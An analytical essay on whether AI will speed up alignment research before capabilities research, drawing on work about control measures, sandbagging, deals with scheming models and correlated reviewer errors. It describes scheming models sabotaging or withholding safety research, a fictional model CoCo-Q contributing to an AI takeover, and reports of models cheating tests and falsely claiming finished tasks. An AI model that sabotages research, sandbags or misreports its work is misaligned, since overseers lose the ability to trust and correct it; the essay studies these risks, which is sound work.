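Nobody has measured these two factors side by side, but *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, an Alignment Forum post by a writer named Jan, predicts the order in which AI will speed up each of ten research fields to ten times today's pace. Jan expects most capabilities fields to reach that point before most safety fields.

Jan's safety fields are interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), alignment theory, methods for supervising systems more capable than the supervisor, control measures, and tests for dangerous capabilities. His capabilities fields are pre-training algorithms, post-training methods, the production of training data, the software that lets a model act as an agent, and efficiency. He scored every field from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where 10 meant AI could speed up the field most easily. He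 skimmed papers to choose his own scores, asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for theirs, and combined them, giving his own more weight. He weighted the factors by how important he thought they were.

The averages for the two groups of fields, worked out from his scores, are as follows.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour more than by computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
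| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Commercial incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low exposure to scheming | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Data to train on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.2 | 6.5 |

Agent software and efficiency rank as the easiest fields to speed up, and alignment theory as the hardest. Pre-training is the exception among the capabilities fields, scoring below three of the safety fields because progress there depends heavily on computing power, which extra AI labour doesn't supply.

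The result is less certain than the gap in the last row suggests. The two most heavily weighted factors nearly cancel out, since capabilities research has better feedback but safety research is less limited by computing power. Doubling the weight on computing power would shrink the gap from about 1.2 points to 0.1. Jan spent around a week on the forecast and says he is quite uncertain about the weights. His scores also have no unit of time, so we can't use them to estimate whether safety research would lag by a month or by several years, which a developer would need to know.

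One of the readers' objections was that the models may not be scheming at all, which would remove a large obstacle to automating safety research. Jan had already halved the weight on scheming for this reason, and he replied that removing it altogether would not change his conclusion. The arithmetic supports this, since the gap would only fall to about 0.9 points.

The same reader thought that capabilities research would get harder to evaluate. Once models can do most tasks that take a week, developers must give a new model longer tasks and wait for the results to find out whether it is better, or find a quicker test that predicts those results. Efficiency work avoids this problem because it holds capability constant, and pre-training already has a good quick measure. But much of the rest could slow down, while many safety experiments would still take minutes or hours. Jan gladly deferred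 to the reader on this point. Chen and colleagues have nearly the opposite worry, that some alignment faults will appear only after days of work. Both could be right about different problems, which would make the order harder to predict.

Another reader pointed out that some fields benefit from large amounts of mediocre work. A thousand clumsy examples of an AI system hiding a flaw in its code may be useful for testing control measures, whereas a thousand mediocre ideas about pre-training are of little use. Jan agreed that this would favour some safety fields, but he didn't think it affected his conclusion. A further objection in the discussion of *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* was that the next big advance in capabilities may require as much taste and creativity as alignment does, as did the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language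 models. Jan conceded that his forecast matters much less if progress comes from a new approach.

Carlsmith notes that developers will have trouble evaluating AI's work in many fields, including capabilities, which gives them a commercial reason to solve the problem. He finds some comfort in this but doesn't rely on it, because the solutions may come too late. One reader of his essay was more pessimistic and thought capabilities research might be inherently easier to automate. Effort put into automated alignment could not remove that possibility, so the reader concluded that society would need norms or laws to slow capabilities research.

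If Jan's order is right, one-sided distrust makes an existing imbalance worse, while slowing both sides together does not set safety research back. Unlike the one-sided ban, his own proposals favor safety research. A company could let its safety researchers use a new model for a month before anyone uses it to improve capabilities, or commit a fixed share of its computing power to automated safety research. In the illustration, a month's head start would be worth up to 4 units to the safety team.

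### When does caution come free?

The clearest case in which a delay loses little safety research is a general slowdown, because it gives everyone more time. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and four other named authors, recommends one. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China would make a verified deal to prohibit rapid progress driven by automated AI research, and superintelligence would then arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. Under such a deal, a laboratory could spend a long time testing a model before using it and lose little or no safety research. But the plan is only a proposal, and a laboratory that restricts itself today can't count on its rivals to do the same.

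In special circumstances, one country's developers can slow down alone and lose almost none of their lead. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises a rough draft that accompanies the scenario, describes a case in which American companies coordinate with each other but have poor security, and Chinese developers advance mainly by using stolen models and algorithms. If the American companies slow down, the Chinese developers have less to steal, so they slow down too. In the terms used above, k is close to 1 even without an agreement with China.

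A long lead gives a developer room to wait even if the deadline doesn't move. With 36 months instead of 24, the team in the illustration could wait 28 months before using AI. With 15 months, it would have to start using AI at once. Each extra month of lead allows more than a month of extra waiting, because the team can work during the added month at four times its unaided speed. The roadmap applies similar reasoning to a company far ahead of its rivals, which could pause early, while its models are easier to control, and still have time for a second pause when they are more useful.

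Delaying the use of AI also does little harm to safety if little work remains. A team that needs only 24 units of work in 24 months can finish without AI. Carlsmith accepts that alignment could be this easy, that dangerous systems could be a long way off, or both, but he thinks it unwise to count on either. A laboratory that refuses AI help and continues to race is in effect counting on one of them.

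### What is extra time worth?

Carlsmith thinks extra time stays "extremely valuable" even if AI models can do alignment research quickly. Automation makes slowing down AI progress somewhat less urgent, because safety research no longer has to proceed at a human pace. But a company doing a huge amount of automated research in the middle of very rapid AI progress would still be in great danger, and more time would let it do more of the work and do it more carefully. In the illustration, an extra month is worth 1 unit to an unaided team and 4 units to a team with AI help.

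For this reason, he thinks a limited supply of restraint would do the most good in what he calls the "AI for AI safety sweet spot", a period when models are capable enough to improve safety dramatically but still unable to take over, given the safeguards around them. A pause during this period gives AI time to do safety work, while an earlier pause mostly gives people time to do it.

The roadmap makes a similar recommendation for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. By default, the company should keep increasing capabilities until its models could take over AI development and safety research if they were aligned, then pause and use most of its lead to make them trustworthy. The later it slows down, the more its models can speed up safety research. The plan accepts some danger along the way, and according to the draft, AI takeover is arguably still the most likely outcome because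 the company has so little time.

Carlsmith doubts the case for saving restraint for later, partly because the supply of restraint may not be limited in the way the argument assumes. An early slowdown could make a later one easier, because governments and companies would have practised coordinating and built the means to verify an agreement. People also have good reason to be sceptical of a developer who races ahead and promises to slow down at the last moment.

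The useful period may also be too short to matter, or may never come, because models might become able to take over before they can do much for safety. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* makes the same point, that we don't know whether the helpful abilities or the dangerous ones will arrive first. A developer that turns down a weaker model's help to wait for a better moment may find the next model more useful but much harder to use safely.

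### Greenblatt's five plans

The time available for safety work depends on how many people are willing to make sacrifices for it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations, in order of decreasing political will. A published, AI-written abstract of the post outlines them as follows:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time and resources for safety |
|---|---|---|
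| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years, with a slow and controlled transition |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years of lead time |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited share of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none, so the priority is to build political will |

According to the abstract, Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and time accounts for only part of the difference. Governments willing to arrange a ten-year transition would presumably also insist on better security, more testing and more spending on safety. So we can't work out from these two figures how much risk a month of delay adds.

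The plans do show how much the effect of the same precaution depends on the time available. Suppose the team in the illustration has only the time that each plan allows. In ten years it could complete 120 units without AI, twice the 60 it needs, so it could refuse a model it distrusts and still finish. In three years it could wait 28 months before using AI and still complete all 60. Even if it used AI from the first day, it would complete only 48 units in one year, or between 8 and 36 with a lead of 2 to 9 months. Those totals are already too low, and each month spent waiting or testing the model before use would reduce them by another 3 units.

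Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies make most of the decisions. Under these plans, a company acting alone also has the least time to spare for caution. It can still reduce the harm its caution does to safety by applying the same caution to capabilities research, as long as its lead is long enough that no rival overtakes it in the meantime.

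## Can a developer use research from a model that may be scheming?

A company with only a few months' lead may not have time to find out whether its model is scheming. It might still be able to use the model's research if it can keep the model from causing a catastrophe and can check the results. Control measures exist partly to let developers use the work of models they don't trust.

### Safety without trust

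Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, from the time of GPT-4, describes two lines of defence. A developer can try to ensure that its models aren't scheming, which is alignment in a narrow sense, and that a scheming model couldn't cause a catastrophe, which is control. A schemer succeeds only if both defences fail. If there is a 2 per cent chance that a model is scheming and a 10 per cent chance that a schemer would defeat the control measures, the risk is 0.2 per cent.

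Companies with good security already think this way about their staff. They can't be certain that every employee is loyal, so they try to limit the damage a disloyal one could do.

The argument for control assumes that a model's abilities are easier to discover than its goals. A developer that relies on control has to show only that the model cannot defeat the safeguards. Even then, if the developer's tests put the chance of catastrophe from a schemer below 1 per cent, Redwood Research would guess that the true figure was 5 to 20 per cent. It also expects control to fail eventually, as models become much more capable than the people and weaker models that monitor them.

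To use alignment research from a model that may be scheming, a developer needs to be able to tell whether the results are sound, as well as prevent the model from causing harm.

### Carlsmith's three routes

Carlsmith sees three ways to automate alignment research safely despite the possibility of scheming. Scheming may not arise in the models that do the work. If it does, developers may detect and remove it, or they may get safe, useful research from models that are still scheming.

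He finds it plausible that the first models able to do top-level alignment research won't be schemers, especially if they arrive soon and resemble today's models. Alignment research has a long-term goal, but a model can contribute to it without having one. An agent that spends half an hour testing a training method may aim only to get the result of that test. It may also need to know very little about its own situation, so it could lack two of the things scheming requires.

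Carlsmith has also met people who expect that any AI doing serious science at the level of top human experts will scheme by default. One argument is that such work requires a planner with long-term goals. Another is that an AI this capable would start to ask what it really wants and find that this differs from what people want. He notes that people who hold these views are making strong predictions about how much science non-schemers will be able to do. Even if these people are right, developers might still find ways to detect scheming and train it out, with help from models that aren't yet capable enough for top-level research.

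Until developers can reliably detect scheming, they may have to take the same precautions with an honest model as with a scheming one.

Carlsmith sets three conditions for using research from scheming models. The developer must check the work well enough to confirm that it is as good as a top human expert's and that the model hasn't sabotaged it. The developer must also overcome sandbagging, so that the model produces work of this quality, and must prevent the model from doing harm in other ways during the work. If only the sandbagging condition fails, the developer is safe but gets little research. If either of the other two fails, the result could be catastrophic.

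### Why experiments are safer to accept

People often judge research partly by its source. If a model has done good work on a hundred problems that the developer's staff could check, they have some reason to believe its answer to one that they can't. This reasoning fails for a scheming model, which could do honest work on the first hundred problems in order to be believed on the next. Unless the developer has other evidence about the model's motives that a schemer couldn't fake, it has to rely on checking the research itself.

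Carlsmith is more optimistic about getting empirical research than conceptual research from a scheming model, because staff can rerun the model's experiments. They can check its conceptual arguments only by thinking them through, and the model may have written those arguments to mislead them.

A developer can't rule out sabotage by relying on experiments. Scientists have a good record of judging experiments, but they built it in fields where few people were trying to sabotage the results. A scheming model could design its sabotage to stay hidden long after the review.

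Empirical research could still make conceptual work easier to check. Carlsmith suggests an experiment in which developers keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, and physicists who don't know string theory try to reach the same results with the model's help. In another, researchers would plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps readers find them. If a checking method works in many cases where researchers know the answer, they have some reason to use it where they don't.

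Even so, Carlsmith says that the idea of getting alignment research from active schemers "should scare us". A developer that sees itself heading this way should first look for another plan, such as slowing its capabilities work. Missing a schemer's sabotage is generally worse than missing an honest mistake, because the schemer has aimed the sabotage at work meant to keep people safe.

If a developer does use schemers, it should do so temporarily and aim to get enough alignment research out of them to rule out scheming in later models. If it keeps using more and more capable schemers instead, it will eventually reach one that its control measures can't contain. A developer might also combine the routes, using models without long-term goals for some research and possible schemers only where it is very confident in its checks.

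### Good work withheld

Reviewers can reject bad research from a scheming model, but they can't see the better research it chose to withhold. Suppose a model could produce ten sound research ideas a month but offers only two. Both pass every check, and the laboratory concludes the model is moderately useful. Nothing false has entered the laboratory's research, but it has lost eight ideas, much as if it had refused the model's help with them. The laboratory may also be worse prepared than one that knows it is working without AI, because it believes it is already getting all the help it can.

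A scheming model is likely to sandbag on safety research, since that research could produce methods that expose it or change its goals. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* distinguishes between a model that hides an ability it has and a model that deliberately fails to acquire one during training. The second matters more for safety research, where developers will want to teach models specialised skills. A model that never learns a skill can't use it against people, but the developer still doesn't get the research.

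Training may overcome some sandbagging. In *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* (2023), Carlsmith proposes that, with rare exceptions, people can use existing training methods to get a model to do a task if the model is capable of it, they can check whether it has done it, and the model isn't wildly superhuman. In his example, a computer shows a blue banana on its screen only if someone has hacked it. The developer doesn't know how to hack the computer and the model hates the idea of doing so, but anyone can see whether the banana appears.

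One argument for the hypothesis is that the model already has the ability, and the developer can use the check to decide which behaviour to reward. Carlsmith cites the researcher Carl Shulman, who compares a scheming model to a communist spy on the Manhattan Project. The spy could do useful work and keep his own motives because nobody was adjusting his brain to make him more helpful each time he helped, but developers can do something like this to a model.

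A developer can only reward success when it occurs, so if the model never hacks the computer and the staff don't know how to do it themselves, they have no successful attempt to reinforce. Carlsmith was "pretty unsure" whether the hypothesis was true, and he left open what it means for a model to be capable of a task. If a model counts as capable whenever a little training would bring the ability out, the hypothesis is true by definition and we learn nothing about schemers from it.

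Developers are in a stronger position when they can train the model on good examples of the task. According to Redwood Research, this should bring the model up to the standard of the examples or to the limit of its own ability, whichever is lower. A model trained on the moves of chess grandmasters, for example, should play at grandmaster level if it can, though it might still be hiding an ability to play better. Examples of good human alignment research might likewise get human-level work out of a model without revealing whether it could do more. Redwood is "highly uncertain" how hard sandbagging will be to prevent. It expects training to stop sandbagging easily in some fields and sees little hope in others.

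Research ideas that nobody can check are among the worst cases. If people can't tell which alignment ideas will work, they can only train a model to produce ideas that look good to them. The developer then has trouble both rejecting bad conceptual work and getting good work. Carlsmith hopes that if developers can get honest work on tasks that people can check unaided, they can use it to check harder tasks, and then get honest work on those too.

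### Useful before uncontrollable

Getting safe research from a schemer is possible only if models become useful before people lose the ability to contain them. Redwood Research discusses three thresholds that a model may cross as it becomes more capable:

| Threshold | What it means |
|---|---|
| Very dangerous | The model could cause an existential catastrophe if nobody took countermeasures |
| Transformatively useful | It could substantially reduce the risk from later AIs, probably by speeding up research and some other tasks by a large factor, perhaps 30 |
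| Uncontrollable | No feasible control measures would be enough to contain it |

Redwood expects the first transformatively useful models to be very dangerous. To speed up research that much, a model would need broad knowledge, skill at software and complicated planning, and an understanding of its own situation. The same abilities would help it gain power. So there may be no level of capability at which models are this useful but inherently harmless. Developers who use such models would then have to rely on countermeasures to prevent catastrophic harm.

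Redwood argues that such a range exists because a model can do useful research without being far better than every human team, but probably cannot defeat careful control measures unless it is that much better in at least some fields. The fields that worry Redwood are hacking, persuasion, and manipulating scientific results or conceptual arguments. By contrast, superhuman skill at the board game Go would not be a threat. Redwood admits that its optimism is hard to justify briefly because it comes from thinking through many separate cases.

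Doing research and manipulating it take closely related skills, which is a particular problem for this argument. A model that gets better at alignment research will probably also get better at making bad alignment research look good. The useful range therefore probably ends sooner for conceptual work than for experiments that other people can repeat.

A developer may also pass through this range quickly. Redwood thinks that if a company builds more capable models as fast as it can, an uncontrollable model might follow less than a year after a transformatively useful one. It hoped that leading developers would have one to three years before other developers created serious risk, and that they would put off building anything uncontrollable during that time.

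Redwood gives the example of a laboratory that needs 30 years of unaided research to make all earlier safety work obsolete, and three months to set up its control measures. With a model that makes research 30 times faster, the research takes a year, so the laboratory finishes in 15 months. With a model that makes research 3,000 times faster, the research takes about four days, but setting up still takes three months. The second model is a hundred times faster than the first but saves only about a year, and it may be much harder to control.

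Most companies under Greenblatt's Plan C would not have 15 months. A laboratory with a nine-month lead that spent three months setting up would have six months left for accelerated research. That equals 15 years of unaided work, half of what it needs. With a two-month lead, it wouldn't finish setting up. It could gain time by preparing before the model arrives. These totals hold only if people can check the research as fast as the model produces it.

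### Does danger come first?

Some people think AI models will pose significant risk before they speed up research much. Thomas Kwa debated this in the online exchange *We can pause early (before AIs pose significant risk) at little cost*. He listed the need to pause AI development early for this reason as one way he might be wrong, but thought the evidence so far mostly ruled it out.

Another participant's best guess was that it was true. This person argued that current models aren't dangerous, but that this isn't evidence about a model that could make the relevant research even twice as fast.

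Kwa replied that models were improving at software engineering and mathematics faster than they were becoming misaligned or better at covert sabotage. For serious danger to arrive before a twofold speed-up, both misalignment and the ability to sabotage would have to increase suddenly. He granted that the picture was unclear, because good tests of alignment don't exist and models might soon begin to reason in a form that people can't read. He was also unsure how fast models were improving at research taste, the judgement of what is worth trying. He would change his mind if their research taste stopped improving while misbehaviour became more frequent or more serious.

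Technical workers' reports to METR suggest that some are now near a twofold speed-up. If those reports are roughly right, Kwa's expectation has held so far, since no model has caused a catastrophe. But a twofold speed-up is far smaller than Redwood's thirtyfold one. Kwa's trend in misalignment also covers only the misbehaviour that people have noticed, and a scheming model would try to hide its own.

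Kwa also listed the possibility that people will still have to do safety research themselves after AI has taken over capabilities research, because safety research is harder to verify. Models could then be useful and controllable for years without helping much with alignment.

### CoCo-Q and the offer of a deal

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* opens with a fictional AI company in March 2028 whose model, CoCo-Q, has fully automated software engineering. The safety team is hurrying to prepare for CoCo-Q's successor, CoCo-R, and has no idea whether either model is scheming. Since there has been no major incident, company leaders and governments see no reason to slow down.

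CoCo-Q is in fact scheming. It would like to seize power but knows that it would probably fail, so it never tries and does most of what people ask. Occasionally it secretly sabotages alignment research where its work is hard to evaluate. In December the company deploys CoCo-R, which is also misaligned and is capable enough to automate all of AI research. An AI takeover eventually follows.

Control measures help keep CoCo-Q from causing a catastrophe, but the company fails to recognise that the model is scheming and misses out on good safety research it could have produced. Recognising the scheming would have given the company a strong reason to delay CoCo-R, and with more good safety research it might have made CoCo-R safe. Redwood's essay argues that the company could have discovered the scheming and got more of this research by offering CoCo-Q a deal.

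A developer could offer the model a deal. The model would reveal its misalignment, stop its sabotage, contribute its best research ideas and report the security flaws it knew about. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation that represents the model's interests. The foundation could spend some of the money once people had verified part of the model's help, and would invest most of the rest until they had better tools for judging whether the model had kept the deal. This could elicit work that checking can't, because it gives a schemer a reason to volunteer what it would otherwise withhold.

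Redwood is considering early schemers, which have no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a model can expect a more capable one to replace it soon, and the successor may not share its goals. Some early schemers would be satisfied with little, for instance if they cared about their own well-being or about animal welfare. Even a model that wanted as much as possible might accept a deal. If it has a 1 in 200 chance of getting everything through a takeover, a guaranteed share of more than 0.5 per cent would be worth more to it. If it thinks people are only 50 per cent likely to keep their promise, they must offer more than 1 per cent.

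This makes credibility the main obstacle. AI models aren't legal persons and can't sue over a broken contract. They may also know that developers sometimes train models on invented facts, and could suspect that the offer is one. A larger offer can make up for some doubt, but an implausibly large one may add to it. Negotiating is also risky for the model, because the company learns whatever the model admits, even if they never reach an agreement. Redwood Research is tentatively optimistic that developers can make credible commitments, and suggests that they build a record of keeping small promises to AIs and pay at once when a model's improvement is easy to verify.

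The developer, in turn, has to decide which models to pay. A model with no hidden goals might claim to be a schemer because its training data described such deals. A real schemer could accept the money and continue to sabotage work that nobody can check. It would have some reason to keep its word, since it would collect most of its payment only if people are still in charge later.

### Do control measures hide the danger?

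Jan Kulveit argues in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* that control measures could do harm by preventing small failures. He calls this mostly a guess about how events will unfold. If developers are doing reasonably well at alignment, he expects control to make little difference. If they are failing, he thinks control will stop some misaligned models that the rest of society would have stopped anyway, since governments and other institutions are hard to overthrow. Without control, society would have had a moderately serious accident to learn from.

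Kulveit compares control to a dam that holds back the floods that come every one, five or ten years, but not the one that comes every fifty. People feel safe and build near the river, so the great flood does more damage than it would have without the dam. He doubts that an attempt caught inside a company would affect the public as much as a visible accident. The company would have strong incentives to report only that its safety systems had worked. He points out that aviation authorities often knew about a problem but acted only after people had died.

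Greenblatt replied that developers who look for misbehaviour are more likely to produce evidence of danger than those who don't. He thinks a capable schemer would mostly avoid visible accidents. Its best strategies would be to sabotage research or secretly gain access. People outside the company would never see either, and without control measures the company might not notice them. An escaped model might cause a public scare, but Greenblatt expects few escapes to do obvious damage before the model has a real chance of taking over. He also values control because it can prevent a disaster directly and might let developers get useful alignment work from schemers.

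Kulveit was not persuaded. He thinks seeking power secretly is much harder than seeking it openly, so even quite intelligent models would make mistakes that people would notice. He expects accidents of every size and would rather have the early ones come from weaker models. He also doubts that a company would shut down after catching its own model committing sabotage, whereas Redwood counts such a catch as a success largely because it should make a shutdown more likely. Another participant objected that his argument amounted to letting a medium-sized catastrophe happen. Kulveit answered that he wasn't proposing that anyone cause accidents deliberately.

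The disagreement is partly about how schemers behave and partly about who learns of a failed attempt. CoCo-Q's story fits either view. Kulveit could say that control measures prevented the incident that would have alarmed governments, while Greenblatt could say that, without those measures, a schemer that careful would have waited or succeeded. Neither has data on actual schemers to settle this. But much of Kulveit's concern is about companies keeping the evidence to themselves, and companies could keep their control measures and still publish the evidence in detail, either voluntarily or because governments require it.

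Kulveit would still doubt the research itself. He is pessimistic about getting any useful alignment work from scheming AIs, and John Wentworth, another critic of control research, thinks the field focuses on the wrong danger. Kulveit also expects models to influence the people who work with them in ways that would be hard to evaluate, for instance through long conversations about alignment. Greenblatt is less worried about this but agrees that developers should study whether models could mislead staff in ways that cause serious harm.

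## How much is the forgone research worth?

Refusing a model's help makes later systems less safe only if the refused research would have made them safer. The safety team that needed 60 units of research counted every unit as sound progress, but AI models could produce a lot of flawed research that looks sound, even if none of them is scheming.

Suppose the laboratory's model devises a method for detecting deception in the successor. If the method works, the staff can catch a fault they would have missed had they refused the model's help. If the method fails and the staff find out, they have wasted some time reviewing it, and refusing would have lost them nothing. But the method might fail and still pass every test the staff run. They could then deploy a successor they would otherwise have held back, in which case refusing would have been safer.

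False confidence does most of its harm by changing decisions. A misleading report can therefore do much more harm at a careful company, which would have waited without good evidence, than at one that was going to deploy the successor model anyway.

### Errors without scheming

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes the most detailed case that automated alignment research could mislead its users. It describes a programme in which each generation of AI agents helps people do the safety research for the next. Before deploying a new agent, the developer estimates the probability that it is scheming. This overall safety assessment could be a formal report or one person's judgement.

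Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a developer that believes the programme has succeeded when it has failed. They set aside cases where a scheming agent sabotages the research. They also set aside cases where nobody finds a way to align the next agent, since the developer then at least knows that it has no solution.

Bowkis and colleagues base their argument on research that is hard to check. A developer can't safely test a powerful system by putting it where it could do serious damage, so researchers study substitutes, such as the system's answers on honesty tests or weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Somebody then has to judge what the results imply about the real system and how much all the evidence shows together. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. Agents that learn from this judgement will pick up its flaws, and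 human reviewers will tend to overlook the resulting errors.

Scientists have always made mistakes of this kind. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Later experiments expose such errors in physics, but they do so less reliably in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. Alignment researchers could discover their mistake by deploying a misaligned AI, and by then it may be too late to correct it.

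Today's models already produce misleading work. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29 per cent of samples. People can now catch many such errors fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to become harder to catch as developers give agents work that is more difficult to verify.

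### Why AI errors could be harder to catch

If people judge alignment research badly, they will also misjudge their own. A laboratory that refuses AI help still has to decide whether its next model is safe, and it has less evidence for that decision. Carlsmith points out that anyone who thinks people could solve alignment unaided must also think they could recognise a solution. But he adds that people usually have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good research, and may not have such evidence about a model.

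The case against automated research depends on AI errors being worse than human ones or harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect them to be harder to find.

Developers train agents by rewarding work that people approve of, which tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave those they don't. Human researchers also want approval, but Bowkis and colleagues think the pressure on agents is stronger.

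Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", from which the model under test would learn that it was being tested. A reviewer could easily correct this but might not think to look for it. Models can also pick up subtle clues about who wrote a text, so an agent could reveal a test in ways that a reviewer wouldn't know how to check for.

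People may be unable to find some errors. The alignment of a superintelligence could depend on arguments that use unfamiliar concepts, or on patterns that an AI has learned from more data than anyone could read. This problem matters more for research on a system far beyond human ability than for research on the next model.

Another reason is that agents can write more than people can carefully read, and reviewers under pressure miss more. A laboratory could limit its agents to what its staff can review, but it would then lose some of the speed that made the agents attractive.

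The fifth reason is that agents may share their mistakes. Copies of one model have the same weights (the numbers set by training) and learned from the same data, so a hundred copies could all make the same error. A hundred human researchers would bring at least somewhat different habits and assumptions.

Errors could multiply further if agents start choosing how to measure success. People invented performance gap recovered, the measure that agents then tried to raise. If an agent invents a flawed measure, the flaw affects all the research that uses it. Chen and colleagues avoided this by fixing the benchmarks in advance.

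### Adding up evidence that shares a flaw

A developer can also reach a false conclusion from research that contains no errors. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, and that together seem to make scheming very unlikely. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory is wrong, then none of the papers is good evidence, and the true probability of scheming is much higher than the developer believes.

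An illustration with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a laboratory has five tests for scheming, each of which misses a scheming model 20 per cent of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose the tests share one flaw, so that a model which gets past one of them gets past them all. The chance that all five miss is then 20 per cent, which is 625 times higher. The laboratory has learned nothing from the last four tests.

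Most real cases will fall between these extremes. Reliability engineers call the share of a component's failures that have a common cause the beta factor, and *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies it to AI systems that audit each other. If the beta factor of the five tests is 10 per cent, a common cause makes all of them miss 2 per cent of the time, and adding more tests with the same weakness cannot bring the rate at which they all miss below that.

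The table adds two more invented assumptions, that the laboratory initially puts the probability of scheming at 10 per cent and that an honest model always passes.

| How the five tests are related | Chance that all five miss a schemer | Probability of scheming after five passes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.03% | 0.004% |
| A tenth of misses have a common cause | 2% | 0.2% |
| All misses have a common cause | 20% | 2.2% |

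The laboratory sees the same five passes in every row. If it wrongly assumes the tests are independent, it could underestimate the risk by a factor of about 600.

Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as two papers' reliance on the same technique. Others may stay hidden until circumstances change. If the next agent learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail at once. A developer could try to simplify the problem by having an agent pick out the few most important papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

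### How independent are AI reviewers?

Having several AI models check the same work for errors helps less than the number of models suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families and found that it gave about as much information as two independent judges would. Judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

A simple formula estimates the number of effective votes from the number of judges, n, and the average correlation between their errors, ρ:

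effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*SynthAVE* (2026) applies this calculation to 21 AI judges of product data for online shops. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than three independent votes.

Buying models from different companies solves only part of the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, developers will be tempted to rely on them more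 for review, and the models' remaining mistakes may overlap more.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the questions had yes-or-no outcomes. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every such question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

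Of these tests, the one in Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) is the closest to research review. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and the eleven together caught 93. The other seven errors got past every system, although the chance of even one doing so would have been under 2 per cent if the systems' misses had been independent. Litvak had created all seven by removing information from the papers, such as a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

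Using several reviewers cut the number of missed errors from 29 to 7. But the test covered one field, Litvak checked only some of the planted errors by hand, and he didn't count false alarms. The missing statements also show that a long list of AI criticisms may give false comfort, because reviewers can find dozens of faults in what a paper says and fail to notice what it leaves out.

### Would developers believe the research?

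One reader of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues thought it overstated the danger of false confidence. People who delegate work usually trust the result less than they would trust their own. If they know that AI research contains errors but can't tell where, it will change their minds less. Millions of AI-written papers might then persuade them only as much as thousands of human-written ones. This reader thought the main effect would be a large loss of productivity.

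On this account, most of the bad research would be useless rather than misleading, and a developer that refused it would lose far less than one would expect from the number of papers. One of the paper's authors agreed that knowing how much to trust AI research is probably a core difficulty, and wondered whether better tools could help people find the good work.

General scepticism is a weak defence against a specific hidden flaw, however. In the illustration, the laboratory could double its estimate of each test's miss rate to 40 per cent and still put the chance of five misses at only 1 per cent if it assumed that the tests were independent. A shared flaw makes the actual chance 20 per cent. A company in a race also has a reason to be less sceptical of research that supports going ahead.

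### Wentworth and Shlegeris on the larger danger

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, John Wentworth (2025) thinks plausible but wrong research is a more likely cause of disaster than scheming by early AI systems. He starts with a simple two-stage model. First, AI systems of roughly human ability greatly speed up research. Then somebody builds superintelligence, which he expects to be catastrophic unless people have solved hard technical problems by then.

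In the disaster he considers typical, a company asks its early systems to solve these problems, and they produce "slop", work that looks fine at first glance. The company can't test the solution on a superintelligence without risking catastrophe, and its alignment team has only worked on weaker systems. It believes the problem is solved and goes ahead, which can happen without anyone deceiving it on purpose.

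Wentworth describes several variations. The systems may flatter the team by arguing that its favourite ideas will work. If researchers ask a system to criticise its own proposal, it may give a convincing but fatally flawed defence, because convincing a few particular people is easier than solving the problem. Somebody may show that the system isn't scheming, which would be good news but wouldn't make its research correct. In other variations, the company's leaders never ask for alignment research, or want it only for appearances. Refusing AI help would change little then, since nobody was going to act on the results.

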